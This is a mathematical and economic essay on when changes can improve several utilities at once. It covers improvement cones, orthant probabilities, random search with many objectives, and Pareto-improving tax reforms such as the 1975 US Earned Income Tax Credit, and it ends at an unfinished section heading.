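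Special coincidences can change the dimension of the stationary set. Gebken and colleagues give an example with three utilities and two controls. Two of the utilities have ideal points at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the third, −x_2², depends only on the second control. The stationary set consists of the segment between the two ideal points and the whole line x_2 = 0, so it has no area even though there are more utilities than controls. At (5, 0), for instance, moving towards (0, 0) raises the first two utilities, but no direction raises the third because it is already at its peak.

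Another of their examples has three utilities with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). If all three fell with the squared distance from their ideal points, the stationary set would be the segment from the first point to the last. In the example, the middle utility instead falls with the fourth power of the distance in the second control, and the stationary set includes a region with positive area. Thin stationary sets are therefore fragile when m is greater than n.

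Even when the stationary set is solid, its boundary can be found without considering all the utilities at once. Gebken and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, it is enough to consider subsets no larger than the greatest number of linearly independent gradients, which is at most n. For example, with a hundred ideal points in the plane, the stationary set is a polygon and each of its edges joins two ideal points.

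### Whether another variable always resolves the conflict

These results may seem to support the optimistic argument that nobody is ever really at the frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal points. According to this argument, people think they have reached the frontier only because they consider just a few variables. If they considered everything they could change, some change would have to improve every utility.

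The argument applies to variables we can control. It fails if "variable" means another good to pursue, because adding a utility never enlarges the improvement cone. A new good helps only if pursuing it involves changing something that was previously fixed.

A new control doesn't always help either. Suppose that x is stationary with a unique set of multipliers, and that the new control raises the utilities at rates h_1, …, h_m. The longer gradients can cancel only under the old multipliers, since the old entries must still cancel. So the new control creates a common improving direction exactly when

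λ_1 h_1 + … + λ_m h_m ≠ 0.

In the blocked library case the multipliers are equal, so a control helps unless its three rates add up to zero. Renting out the room helps because its rates are 0, 0 and 1. Sunday opening would not help if it had the same effects as longer hours on other days, because its rates would be 2, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. An extra control helps only if it affects the utilities differently from the existing controls. If two people divide a fixed sum and each cares only about their own share, every control has opposite effects on them, so adding controls never helps.

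A control that helps may not help much. Suppose two utilities conflict over one control and a second control has a small effect ε on one of them, so the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, ε). They are independent for any nonzero ε, so a common improving direction exists, but the margin is only about ε/2. If ε = 0.01, the direction (1, 200) raises both utilities at rate 1, but the rate per unit of length is only 0.005, and errors of that size in the gradients could remove the common improvement. If the gradients change at a rate of up to 1 per unit of distance, the largest gain the earlier bound guarantees to both utilities is 0.0000125.

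Random gradients over many controls are usually much better than this. With 1,000 controls, the typical cosine between two random gradients is about 0.03, so three of them are nearly perpendicular. For three perpendicular unit gradients, the margin is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The optimistic argument is therefore strongest when the new controls affect the utilities about as much as the old ones do. Adding many variables with negligible effects increases the number of dimensions but adds little room for improvement.

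We also have reason to doubt that the gradients at the current position are random, because people have often already made the changes that everyone wanted. Each such change moves them closer to a point where the gradients cancel. Suppose three utilities fall with the squared distance from their ideal points, now with 1,000 controls. From a random starting point, a common improvement is certain to exist. But a step equal to a quarter of the point in the gradient hull nearest the origin, as in the room example, halves the distance to the triangle of ideal points, where the gradients cancel. This holds in any number of dimensions. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the distance remains, and Wendel's theorem describes this position less well than the starting point.

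Pareto-optimal points exist in every dimension if the set of available options is compact (closed and bounded) and the utilities are continuous. For any positive weights, some option then maximizes the weighted sum of the utilities, and by Geoffrion's theorem that option is Pareto-optimal. Adding a control may mean that the old optimum is no longer Pareto-optimal, but the enlarged set of options, if compact, still has Pareto-optimal points.

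The library reaches one when it runs out of hours to rent. Suppose that the room is available for at most 40 hours a week. The library can keep moving along (0, 1, 4) until it rents out all 40. The limit then binds, and its gradient is (0, 0, −1), because renting for longer would violate it. The equation

1/3 (2, 1, 0) + 1/3 (−1, 2, 0) + 1/3 (−1, −3, 1) + 1/3 (0, 0, −1) = (0, 0, 0)

shows that no common improvement remains, just as before the library started renting out the room.

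Each constraint may therefore count as another utility when we compare the number of controls with the number of utilities. This is exact in a case from Tikhomirov's paper, where a single linear objective is subject to M independent constraints, each with a symmetric random gradient. By Wendel's theorem, the objective can rise without limit with probability P(n, M + 1), which is about 0.02 for ten controls and 30 constraints. If every control has both an upper and a lower limit, the constraints include pairs with exactly opposite gradients, and the objective can't rise without limit however many controls there are.

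## A random change judged by many utilities: how fast the odds fall

If the library can rent out its meeting room, some packages of changes raise all three utilities, but a package picked at random rarely does. Only 0.7% of directions raise all three when rental and opening hours are measured in hours a week and the book budget in thousands of pounds. The share falls as the number of utilities grows, at a rate that depends on the angles between their gradients.

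### Half the odds for each added utility

Fix a direction v and draw a gradient g from a continuous distribution in which every gradient is as likely as its opposite. The rate g·v is then positive with probability 1/2. With m independent draws, the chance that v raises every utility is

2^−m.

This probability is about 0.1% for 10 utilities and one in a million for 20. The number of controls doesn't enter the calculation, so the probability doesn't depend on it.

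Because the result holds for every v, it also holds for a v chosen at random. The share of directions in the improvement cone is therefore 2^−m on average over all draws of the gradients, with an empty cone counted as zero. *A refinement of the Sylvester problem* (Kabluchko and Panzo, 2025) calls this share the angle of the cone.

### More cones, but smaller ones

This seems to conflict with Wendel's theorem, by which extra controls raise the probability P(n, m) that a common improving direction exists. The two results are compatible because the cones also get smaller. The overall average share is P(n, m) times the average share when a cone exists, so the latter is

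2^−m / P(n, m).

For 20 utilities it works out as follows.

| Controls n | Chance that a cone exists | Average share when it exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004% | 1 in 40 |
| 5 | 1% | 1 in 10,072 |
| 10 | 50% | 1 in 524,288 |
| 20 or more | 100% | 1 in 1,048,576 |

The last column comes from counting the regions in Wendel's proof. Twenty lines through the origin cut the plane into 40 sectors, and the improvement cone, when there is one, is equally likely to be any of them, so it covers 1/40 of the plane on average. With ten controls, 20 hyperplanes make 524,288 regions, and the average share falls to about 2 in a million. A common improvement hardly ever exists with two controls, but when it does, a few dozen random tries will usually find it. With 20 controls one always exists, but a random search will almost certainly miss it.

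Not every utility narrows the cone. A formula that Hug and Schneider use for random cones gives the average number of non-redundant gradients when a common improving direction exists. For 20 utilities and ten controls, the average is 16.3, so three or four utilities are usually redundant. When both numbers are large and there are more than twice as many utilities as controls, the number of utilities that narrow the cone is only about twice the number of controls.

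### From angles to odds

So far the gradients have been random. For a fixed set of gradients, the share of improving directions depends only on the angles between them. To see this, choose v by drawing each of its entries from the standard normal distribution, which favours no direction over any other. If the gradients have unit length, each rate g_i·v is then also a standard normal number. The correlation between two rates is g_i·g_j, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The share is therefore the probability that m correlated normal numbers are all positive, which statisticians call an orthant probability. (An orthant is the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant.)

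Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give the known formulas. For two utilities with correlation ρ, Sheppard found

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Since ρ is the cosine of the angle φ, this is the familiar (180° − φ)/360°. For three utilities the probability is

1/8 + [arcsin(ρ_12) + arcsin(ρ_13) + arcsin(ρ_23)]/(4π),

which *On the 100% Rule of Linear Programming* (2026) credits to a 1953 paper by David. In terms of angles it is simpler:

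(360° − φ_12 − φ_13 − φ_23) / 720°.

The formula for three follows from the formula for two. Let p be the chance that all three utilities rise. By symmetry, p is also the chance that all three fall. Count the directions in which at least one utility falls: add the three single chances of 1/2, subtract the chances that each pair falls together, and add back p. All three utilities rise in the remaining directions, so

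p = 1 − 3/2 + (p_12 + p_13 + p_23) − p,

where p_ij is the share for a pair. Solving for p gives half the sum of the pair shares minus 1/4, and substituting the pair formula gives the result above. The same count for four utilities has p with a plus sign on both sides, so p cancels and the equation tells us nothing about it. Pinasco and colleagues note that no closed formula is known for four or more.

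In the blocked library case, the angles between the gradients are 90°, 135° and 135°. They add up to 360°, so the share is zero. With the meeting room, the third gradient makes an angle of about 132.4° with each of the others. The sum drops to 354.8°, which is 5.2° short of 360°, so the share is 5.2/720, or about 0.7%.

### Utilities that mostly agree

If all the gradients are perpendicular, the rates are independent and the share is exactly 2^−m. Rival accounts of the same values will probably agree more than that. A simple model gives every pair of rates the same positive correlation ρ. We can then write each rate as a shared part plus an individual part,

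√ρ W + √(1−ρ) E_i,

where W and all the E_i are independent standard normal numbers. Once W is known, the utilities rise or fall independently. Each rises with probability Φ(W√(ρ/(1−ρ))), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x. The chance that all of them rise is the average of the m-th power of this over W:

∫ Φ(w√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^m φ(w) dw,

where φ is the standard normal density. This replaces an m-dimensional integral by a one-dimensional one. *Angles of orthocentric simplices* (2025) has a version for individual parts of different sizes, in which a product of different probabilities takes the place of the m-th power.

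At ρ = 1/2, which means an angle of 60° between every two gradients, we don't need the integral. All the rates are positive when W + E_i > 0 for every i, or in other words when −W is lower than every E_i. But −W and the E_i are m + 1 independent draws from the same distribution, and each is equally likely to be the lowest. The chance is therefore exactly

1/(m + 1).

The table below compares this case with three others. Equal correlations below 1 make the gradients linearly independent, so all four cases need at least m controls.

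| Angle between every two gradients | ρ | Share for m = 10 | Share for m = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.1% | about 10^−30 |
| 70.5° | 1/3 | 4.4% | 0.09% |
| 60° | 1/2 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 48.2° | 2/3 | 15.7% | 4.4% |

With perpendicular gradients, one more utility halves the odds. At 60°, halving the odds takes roughly twice as many utilities. In general the share falls roughly as

m^(−(1−ρ)/ρ).

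The utility that benefits least determines the exponent. Among m individual parts, the most negative is typically around −√(2 ln m). The shared part must outweigh it, so W must exceed about √((1−ρ)/ρ) × √(2 ln m). The chance that a normal number exceeds x falls roughly as e^(−x²/2), so the chance that W is this large falls roughly as the power of m above. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) turns this argument into a proof. Pinasco and colleagues had already proved bounds that are tight up to logarithmic factors and have the same exponent, which they write as 1 − 1/ρ.

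The logarithmic factors are visible at ρ = 1/3, where the exponent is 2. The integral then equals 2√π M_(m+2) / ((m+1)(m+2)), where M_k is the average value of the largest of k independent standard normal numbers. The denominator grows like m², which gives the exponent of 2, and the numerator grows slowly, like √(2 ln m). Going from 10 to 100 utilities cuts the share by a factor of 51, compared with 100 if the share fell exactly as 1/m².

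Real gradients won't all be the same angle apart, but the equal-angle cases still give lower bounds. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) explains that, by Slepian's inequality, raising the correlations of normally distributed variables while keeping their variances fixed raises their orthant probability. So at least 1/(m + 1) of all directions improve every utility if no two gradients are more than 60° apart, and at least 2^−m do if no two are more than 90° apart.

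The inequality follows from Plackett's identity. If the angle between two utilities' gradients narrows slightly while all the other angles stay fixed, the share grows, for each degree, by 1/360 times the chance that the remaining utilities all rise in a random direction that leaves these two unchanged. That chance can't be negative, so the share can't fall. If there are no other utilities, the chance is 1, and we recover the formula for two.

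Angles above 90° between gradients reduce the share of random changes that improve every utility. For three gradients, the share is 12.5% when they are perpendicular, 8.3% when each pair is 100° apart, and 0.4% at 119°. At 120° the gradients cancel and the share is zero.

### Sampling and solving

A tiny improvement cone can still contain a good direction. Suppose that m unit gradients are perpendicular, and take

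v = (g_1 + … + g_m)/√m.

This direction has length one and raises every utility at rate 1/√m. No unit direction raises them all faster, because the squares of the m rates add up to at most one. For 100 utilities the rate is 0.1, a tenth of the rate possible with only one utility. A random direction improves all 100 with probability about 10^−30.

With as many controls as utilities, a random direction changes the utilities at the same typical speed as the solution. In both cases the squares of the rates add up to one, so a typical rate is 1/√m in size, but the solution's rates are all positive. With more controls than utilities, the solution is also faster, because part of a random direction then points where no utility changes.

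Agreement helps solving as well as sampling. If every two gradients have correlation ρ, the best direction is along their average and raises every utility at rate

√(ρ + (1−ρ)/m).

At ρ = 1/2 the best equal rate is 0.71 for 100 utilities, and it never falls below 0.707 however many there are. *On the Approximability of Boolean Max-k-CSP* (2026) proves, in the terms used here, that if some unit direction raises all m utilities at the same rate and that rate is above 1/√m, the share of improving directions exceeds 2^−m by an exponential factor. This can happen even if some gradients are more than 90° apart.

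Solving requires the gradients, but measuring them usually takes far less computation than trying random changes. *On Gradients and Hybrid Evolutionary Algorithms for Real-Valued Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bosman, 2012) describes the standard method, which is to evaluate a function at the current point, then change each control slightly in turn and evaluate it again. With 100 controls, this takes 101 evaluations of each utility, compared with 10^30 random attempts. The measurements can be inaccurate, because a change that is too large misses how the slope varies and one that is too small produces numerical errors.

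Bosman also derives the whole set of best directions for m objectives, where a direction is best if no other direction does better on every objective. There are usually infinitely many of them, and choosing among them at random does not guarantee that the search converges to the Pareto-optimal set, even when the gradients are known.

In Bosman's experiments, gradients were less useful at first than this comparison suggests. They did little to speed up the early phase of an evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of solutions by random variation and selection, but became more useful for fine-tuning at the end. The experiments aimed to find many different Pareto-optimal solutions, which favours a population over any method that improves one solution at a time. The timing is also consistent with the cone's narrowing near the Pareto-optimal set.

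### Steps of finite size

Everything above assumes very small steps. For larger steps, extra controls reduce the odds even with a single utility. The classic treatment is R. A. Fisher's 1930 model of adaptation. In it, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and its fitness falls with distance from an ideal point. A mutation is a step of fixed length in a random direction.

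Let d be the distance to the ideal point, r the length of the step and θ the angle between the step and the direction of the ideal. The new squared distance is

d² − 2dr cos θ + r²,

which is less than d² only if cos θ > r/(2d). In n dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n. The chance of an improvement is therefore about

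1 − Φ(r√n / (2d)).

If a random step is one fifth as long as the distance to the ideal, its chance of being an improvement is 38% with 10 controls, 16% with 100 and 0.08% with 1,000. With many controls, most of the step goes sideways, which on a curved hill leads down. For a step of length r with n controls, the useful part is only about r/√n, while the loss from curvature depends on the full length r. To keep the odds constant as n grows, the step has to shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

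*Convergence rate of the (1+1)-evolution strategy on locally strongly convex functions* (2022) extends this to hills that are not round. The chance of success is about Φ(−s/2), where s is the step size times the average curvature along a random step, divided by the length of the gradient. The approximation is good when the curvature term varies little between random steps. For a round hill, s is r√n/d, which gives Fisher's formula.

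Shorter steps succeed more often but gain less. If we keep the successful steps and undo the others, the average gain on a round hill is greatest when about 27% of steps succeed. Even then, each attempt shortens the distance to the peak by only about 0.2/n of its length, where n is the number of controls, or 0.2% with 100 controls. The gradient on a round hill points straight to the peak, so if we know it, we can walk there directly.

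To improve several utilities at once, a random step must clear a separate threshold for each. With 100 controls and ten utilities whose ideal points lie at distance 1 from the current point, in perpendicular directions, a step of length 0.2 raises each utility with probability 16%. The chance that it raises all ten is roughly 0.16^10, or one in 100 million, compared with one in 1,024 for a very small step. If the directions to the ideal points are instead 60° apart, the chance is about 0.5% for a step of length 0.2, compared with 9% for a very small one.

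In the equal-angle case, a longer step does not change the exponent of the power law. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* covers thresholds other than zero, which only multiply the power law by a factor that changes more slowly than any power of m. Moderate steps therefore reduce the odds much less when the utilities broadly agree than when their gradients are perpendicular, although the odds fall in both cases.

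### Random search with many objectives

Researchers working on evolutionary algorithms have met the same problem in practice. Many of these algorithms compare solutions by dominance. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. In *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) calculate that one of two random solutions dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1) when there are m independent objectives. This is twice 2^−m because either solution may be the better one. With 16 objectives, there is a 97% chance that none of 1,000 random pairs contains a dominating solution.

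The formula was tested on artificial problems known as NK-landscapes. Each solution was a string of ten zeros and ones, and each objective was the average of ten randomly drawn contributions, one for each position in the string. Across 30 such problems, with between 2 and 20 objectives, the proportion of random pairs in which neither solution dominated the other was close to the prediction. The small differences came from chance correlations between the objectives. As expected, positive correlations made dominance more common and negative ones made it rarer.

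The experiment compared random solutions with each other, whereas an evolutionary algorithm compares a parent with its offspring. For a random parent in these problems, the odds are the same on average. Flipping some of the parent's digits is as likely to raise each objective as to lower it, independently of the other objectives, so the offspring is better on all m objectives with probability 2^−m.

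The odds are much worse for a good parent. Allmendinger and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of strings were Pareto-optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with 20. With seven objectives, each of the 1,023 other strings dominates a given string with probability 1/128, so on average a string should have about eight others that dominate it. Yet about half had none, because the number varies widely, from many for weak strings to few or none for strong ones. An algorithm that keeps the strong strings soon has parents whose offspring almost never dominate them.

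The angles between gradients show how quickly this can happen. Consider 100 utilities that fall with the squared distance from their ideal points, and place these points one unit from the origin along 100 perpendicular axes. They form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and the Pareto-optimal set is the simplex itself. Now add one more control for which all the utilities have the same ideal value, and start at a height h above the centre of the simplex. Every two gradients have the same correlation,

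(h² − 0.01) / (h² + 0.99).

At h = 10 the gradients are almost parallel, and about 40% of all directions improve all 100 utilities. At h = 1 the share is about 1%. At h = 0.1 the gradients are perpendicular and the share is about 10^−30. Even closer to the simplex, the gradients are more than 90° apart, and the share falls to zero on the simplex itself.

The cone of improving directions is wide far from the Pareto-optimal set, which may explain why some researchers think the number of objectives matters less than dominance counts suggest. In *On the influence of the number of objectives*, Schütze, Lara and Coello Coello (2011) propose measuring difficulty by the size of this cone. They conjecture that, for a class of problems in which each objective has a single peak, an extra objective makes the search harder, but not by enough to matter in practice, and they report some experiments that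 support this. In the example above, that is plausible at h = 10 but false at h = 0.1, so the effect of an extra objective depends on how close the search needs to get to the Pareto-optimal set.

Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, use volumes to calculate the odds of improving on a solution near the Pareto-optimal set. They describe each solution by m shortfalls, the amounts by which it misses the ideal value of each objective, and assume that the sum of the shortfalls can't be less than some minimum. They also assume that solutions are spread evenly over the possible combinations of shortfalls up to some maximum sum, which they argue is optimistic because good solutions tend to be harder to generate than bad ones in practice. The chance that a random solution is better than a given one on every objective is then the volume of combinations that are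 better, divided by the total volume.

The paper's formula for the volume of better combinations subtracts too much and turns negative close to the Pareto-optimal set. If the current sum of shortfalls is h above the minimum, and each shortfall is at least h, the better combinations form a small simplex, so the correct volume is h^m/m!, where m is the number of objectives. Halving h therefore divides the chance of a better solution by 2^m, which is 4 for two objectives and about a million for 20.

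Tuning the random changes also becomes harder with more objectives. Purshouse and Fleming (2003), in *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, ran versions of the algorithm NSGA-II with many mutation and recombination settings. As they added objectives, the range of settings that worked well shrank. Standard recombination settings that worked well with a few objectives gave very poor results with many, even with large populations.

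They attribute this partly to what they call dominance resistance and partly to how NSGA-II promotes diversity. When neither of two solutions dominates the other, the algorithm prefers the one with fewer close neighbours. With many objectives, this rule decides nearly every comparison, so selection favours unusual solutions over better ones.

One remedy is to combine the objectives into a single score, but Giagkiozis and Fleming show that the choice of score matters. A popular method scores a solution by its largest weighted shortfall. If all the weighted shortfalls are currently equal, the largest can only fall if they all fall, so the odds of an improvement are the same as under dominance. With a weighted sum of the shortfalls, half of all sufficiently small steps improve the score however many objectives there are, but those steps can make some objectives worse.

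## The US income tax before 1975: looking for a reform that leaves nobody worse off

Economists who study tax reform can estimate the gradients, so they don't have to try changes at random. The utilities belong to actual taxpayers, none of whom may end up worse off, and a direction is a small change to the tax schedule. The reform must also pay for itself, so government revenue acts like one more utility that must not fall.

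### Tax reform as a cone of directions

The best tax system may differ so much from the present one that no government would adopt it in one step. Guesnerie (1977), in *On the direction of tax reform*, therefore looked for small changes that make everyone better off and keep the economy in equilibrium. Each household has a half-space of changes that make it better off, and the cone of acceptable reforms is where all these half-spaces overlap with the half-space of changes the government can afford. Guesnerie (1979), in *Financing Public Goods with Commodity Taxes*, characterised the improving directions when taxes on goods pay for a public good, and studied how large the set of optimal points is. Weymark (1981), in *Undominated directions of tax reform*, narrowed the choice within the cone to directions for which no other feasible direction is better for everyone.

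### The inverse-optimum test

Ahmad and Stern (1984), in *The Theory of Reform and Indian Indirect Taxes*, start from the opposite question of which values would make the existing taxes optimal.

Raising the tax on a good by one rupee per unit costs a household one rupee for each unit it buys. The household may respond by buying less, but by the envelope theorem this has a negligible effect on its welfare when the tax change is small. So each household's gradient is the list of quantities it buys, with a minus sign, multiplied by the value it places on a rupee.

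Suppose household A buys 3 units of food and 1 of clothing, and household B buys 1 unit of food and 2 of clothing. If nobody changed their purchases, an extra rupee of tax per unit would raise 4 rupees from food or 3 from clothing. Now suppose tax already makes up one eighth of the price of food and two thirds of the price of clothing, and each household's spending on each good stays fixed when prices change. When a price rises, households buy fewer units, and the government loses the existing tax on the units they no longer buy. The extra revenue is then 3.5 rupees from food or 1 from clothing.

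Now suppose that these taxes were optimal for a government that gives weight β_A to a rupee for A and β_B to a rupee for B. Raising a little more revenue would then have to do the same weighted harm whichever good it came from, because otherwise the government could do better by taxing one good more and the other less. If we scale the weights so that a rupee of revenue does one unit of harm, this means

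3β_A + β_B = 3.5 and β_A + 2β_B = 1.

The solution is β_A = 1.2 and β_B = −0.1, so the taxes would be optimal only for a government that thought a gain for B was slightly bad.

The negative weight means that some reform benefits everyone. Suppose the tax on food rises by 1 and the tax on clothing falls by 3.2. Household A pays 3 rupees more on food and 3.2 less on clothing, so it gains 0.2. Household B gains 5.4, and revenue rises by 3.5 − 3.2 = 0.3.

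In general, Ahmad and Stern show that exactly one of two things is true. Either some tax change raises revenue without making any household worse off, or some non-negative weights make the present taxes satisfy the conditions for an optimum. They derive this from the Minkowski–Farkas lemma, a close relative of Gordan's theorem. If r is the gradient of revenue and x_h is the list of household h's purchases, the condition on the weights is

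r − β_1 x_1 − … − β_H x_H = 0,

so the welfare weights are multipliers, and revenue has a multiplier of one. If the first alternative holds, the government can use part of the extra revenue to cut the tax on something everyone buys, and then every household gains.

Ahmad and Stern describe their result as a special case of the main finding of Guesnerie's 1977 paper. In *Welfare or Pareto-Improving Directions of Piecemeal Tax Reform*, Haller and Yang connect it with gradient projection, a method that Jean Tirole and Guesnerie had used to adjust taxes step by step.

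If only one set of weights fits, a negative weight proves that a common improvement exists. When several sets fit, a negative weight in one of them is not proof, because another set may have no negative weights. For example, if two households buy exactly the same things, weights of 2 and −1 have the same effect as ½ and ½. Many sets usually fit when there are more households than goods, so Ahmad and Stern also search for a reform directly, by linear programming. They find the tax change that raises the most revenue without making any household worse off, with a limit on how far each tax can move.

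They applied both methods to Indian taxes in 1979–80, dividing goods and households into nine groups each. The weights were unique, and five of the nine were negative, including −126 for the poorest group and −438 for the fourth poorest. The sizes probably mean little, because households with similar incomes buy similar things, so small differences in their purchases greatly affect the weights. But the linear programme confirmed that a common improvement existed. With each tax limited to changing revenue by one rupee, the best reform raised 0.32 rupees without making any group worse off. It raised the taxes on cereals, milk and meat, among other goods, and cut those on sugar, clothing and fuel.

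When Ahmad and Stern divided the households into 28 groups instead of nine, more groups could veto a reform, and the gain fell to 0.21 rupees. The result also depended on the revenue gradient, which measures how revenue responds to taxes. Replacing the estimated taxes with a uniform rate that raised the same total changed these responses by no more than about 14%, but removed every common improvement. Ahmad and Stern think it unlikely that Indian taxes were uniform, but moderate errors in the revenue gradient could still decide whether a common improvement exists.

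### The revenue function of an income tax

An income tax can have a different marginal rate at every income, so there are infinitely many controls. Economists also usually model taxpayers as a continuum, which makes the number of utilities infinite too. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Hansen (2023), in *Pareto-Improving Tax Reforms and the Earned Income Tax Credit*, show that a single curve is still enough to tell whether a reform can make some taxpayers better off and none worse off.

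A reform changes the tax on earnings y by a small multiple of h(y), where h is the direction of reform and h(0) = 0. The government shares any change in revenue equally among everyone, including people with no earnings. Let G(h) be the revenue gain per person. By the envelope theorem, the reform changes the welfare of someone who earns y at a rate proportional to

G(h) − h(y).

The reform is a common improvement if G(h) is greater than h(y) at every income that somebody earns.

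To define the revenue function R(y), suppose the government raises the marginal rate in a very short bracket at y, by just enough that everyone who earns more pays one extra dollar. R(y) is the revenue this raises, divided by the whole population. If nobody changed their behaviour, R(y) would be the share of people who earn more than y. Any reform is a combination of such brackets, so

G(h) = ∫ h′(y) R(y) dy,

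where h′(y) is the change in the marginal rate at y.

The revenue function shows three kinds of inefficiency:

- If R(y) is negative, tax rates near y are so high that cutting them raises revenue. Nobody's tax goes up, and everyone shares the extra revenue.
- If R(y) is above 1, raising the rate near y brings in more than a dollar per person. The government can pay this out equally, so even the people who pay the extra dollar gain.
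- If R is higher at y_2 than at some lower income y_1, a reform with two brackets works. Suppose R is 0.2 at $5,000 and 0.3 at $6,000. Cutting the marginal rate near $5,000 to save everyone above it a dollar costs 20 cents per person. Raising the rate near $6,000 to take the dollar back brings in 30 cents. People between the two brackets keep their dollar, nobody pays more, and 10 cents per person is left over.

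So if no common improvement exists, R must lie between 0 and 1 and never rise with income.

### Why two brackets are enough

Conversely, Bierbrauer and colleagues prove that if R lies between 0 and 1 and never rises, no combination of brackets makes everyone better off. They prove this for reforms with any finite number of brackets, then extend the result to every continuous reform by approximation.

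When R is smooth, integration by parts gives a shorter argument. If Y is the highest income, then

G(h) = [1 − R(0)] h(0) + ∫ [−R′(y)] h(y) dy + R(Y) h(Y).

The first term is zero because h(0) = 0, but including it makes the weights on the tax changes add up to one. If R meets the conditions, no weight is negative, so G(h) is a weighted average of the tax changes. An average can't be greater than the largest number in it, so the taxpayer with the largest tax increase, or the smallest cut, does not gain.

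These weights are the multipliers of Gordan's theorem, and also the welfare weights that would make the present tax schedule satisfy the conditions for an optimum. R(y) is the total weight of everyone who earns more than y, and 1 − R(y) is the total weight of everyone else. R(y_1) − R(y_2) is the total weight of people who earn between y_1 and y_2. The conditions on R therefore mean that no group at the top, at the bottom or in the middle has negative total weight. Economists already knew that negative welfare weights were a sign of inefficiency. Bierbrauer and colleagues also proved that a schedule without them allows no small common improvement.

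This also explains why two brackets are enough. If some weights are negative, some range of incomes has a negative total weight, and making the people in that range better off relative to everyone else raises revenue for the government. To change their tax without changing anyone else's, the government needs to alter marginal rates only at the two ends of the range. If the range extends to the top or bottom of the income distribution, one bracket is enough.

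The government can change the tax at each income separately, which gives it infinitely many controls. As a result, only one set of weights, averaged over the people at each income, can make the gradients cancel. This avoids the ambiguity in the Indian case and makes the test simpler.

### Single parents in 1974

In the 1960s, new US welfare programmes gave more generous support to families with little income, especially single mothers, but withdrew it as their earnings rose. If lost benefits are counted as a tax, many single parents faced marginal rates above 70%. In 1975, Congress introduced the Earned Income Tax Credit for working families with children. It cut marginal rates by 10 percentage points on earnings up to $4,000, for a maximum credit of $400, and raised them by 10 points between $4,000 and $8,000, where the credit ran out.

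To estimate R, Bierbrauer and colleagues use a model in which people decide both whether to work and how much:

R(y) = 1 − F(y) − ε y f(y) T′(y) / (1 − T′(y)) − ∫ π(z) f(z) T(z) / (z − T(z)) dz,

where the integral covers all incomes z above y. F(y) is the share of people who earn y or less, and f is the density of incomes. T(z) is the tax on earnings z, including lost benefits, and T′ is the marginal rate. The second term, after 1 − F(y), is the revenue lost because people near y earn less. Its size depends on ε, the percentage by which earnings rise when workers keep 1% more of each extra dollar. The integral is the revenue lost because some people above y stop working. Here π(z) is the percentage of people earning z who would stop if their after-tax earnings fell by 1%.

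The factor T′/(1 − T′) is 2.33 at a marginal rate of 70% but 0.25 at 20%. So where benefits run out and the marginal rate drops, the second term can shrink fast enough for R to rise with income.

The main estimates are for single parents with two children in California, the largest state. The tax schedule combines federal income tax, cash welfare and food stamps in 1974, and the incomes come from the March 1975 Current Population Survey. Bierbrauer and colleagues set ε to 0.33. For single parents, they set the average of π to 0.58, which Jacob Bastian estimated from the effects of the 1975 credit. They let π fall with income.

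They find that R was negative between about $1,500 and $5,400. Cutting marginal rates in that range would have raised revenue, so a single bracket was enough for a common improvement. R also rose between $5,000 and $6,000, so a two-bracket reform could have worked too.

The actual credit had two brackets of the right kind, but in the wrong places. It raised nobody's tax, so it was a common improvement only if it paid for itself. Since both brackets were $4,000 wide and the rate changes were equal in size, this required R to be higher on average between $4,000 and $8,000 than below $4,000, which it wasn't under the main estimates. The credit cut rates below $1,500, where cuts lost revenue, and raised them between $4,000 and $5,400, where rates were already so high that raising them also lost revenue. In the model, the shortfall reduces the payment to all single parents, so those without earnings,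 about 31% of the group, are worse off.

The best reform would have cut marginal rates between $1,246 and $5,748 and raised them between $5,748 and $10,250. Among reforms that change no marginal rate by more than a fixed amount, it guarantees the largest gain to each single parent. This guaranteed gain is the margin again, measured in dollars and with a limit on rate changes instead of unit length. For each percentage point of change in marginal rates, each single parent would have gained at least $12.60 a year, or $71 in 2021 dollars, and someone earning $5,748 would also have received a tax cut of about $45.

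For single people without children, R stayed between 0 and 1 and rose only slightly, in two narrow ranges. The guaranteed gain was about one cent per percentage point, small enough that errors in the estimates could account for it.

In 1979, the government extended the credit with a further two-bracket tax cut for earnings between $4,000 and $10,000. Bierbrauer and colleagues find that this reform was in a direction that made everyone better off, whichever elasticities they assumed. They find that in 1975 the best brackets were wider for parents with more children. The original credit would have been a common improvement if only single parents with one child had received it. Congress made the credit more generous for parents with at least two children in 1991, and for those with at least three in 2009.

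### How far the estimates can be trusted

The evidence that some reform of this kind was possible is stronger than the evidence that the actual credit was one. The credit is a common improvement if the average of π is above 0.84. Some early studies of single mothers found values above 1, but a 2021 study by Henrik Kleven found much smaller ones. The tax system for single parents, however, allowed a common improvement with two brackets even if π is zero, meaning that taxes never affect whether people work.

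The main conclusions mostly held when Bierbrauer and colleagues varied their assumptions and data. They tried other values of ε and allowed for income effects, meaning that people may work less when they receive more money from other sources. They also used other samples and sources for the income distribution, and added payroll taxes and the wealth limits on benefits. Finally, they repeated the calculation for parents with one or three children and for four other large states: New York, Texas, Pennsylvania and Illinois.

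Even after these checks, the results are limited to small reforms. R changes as the government moves in the direction the calculation finds, so a ten-point cut won't necessarily give ten times the gain of a one-point cut. And if R meets the conditions, no small reform benefits everyone, but a large one still might.

### The objection that unanimity protects the status quo

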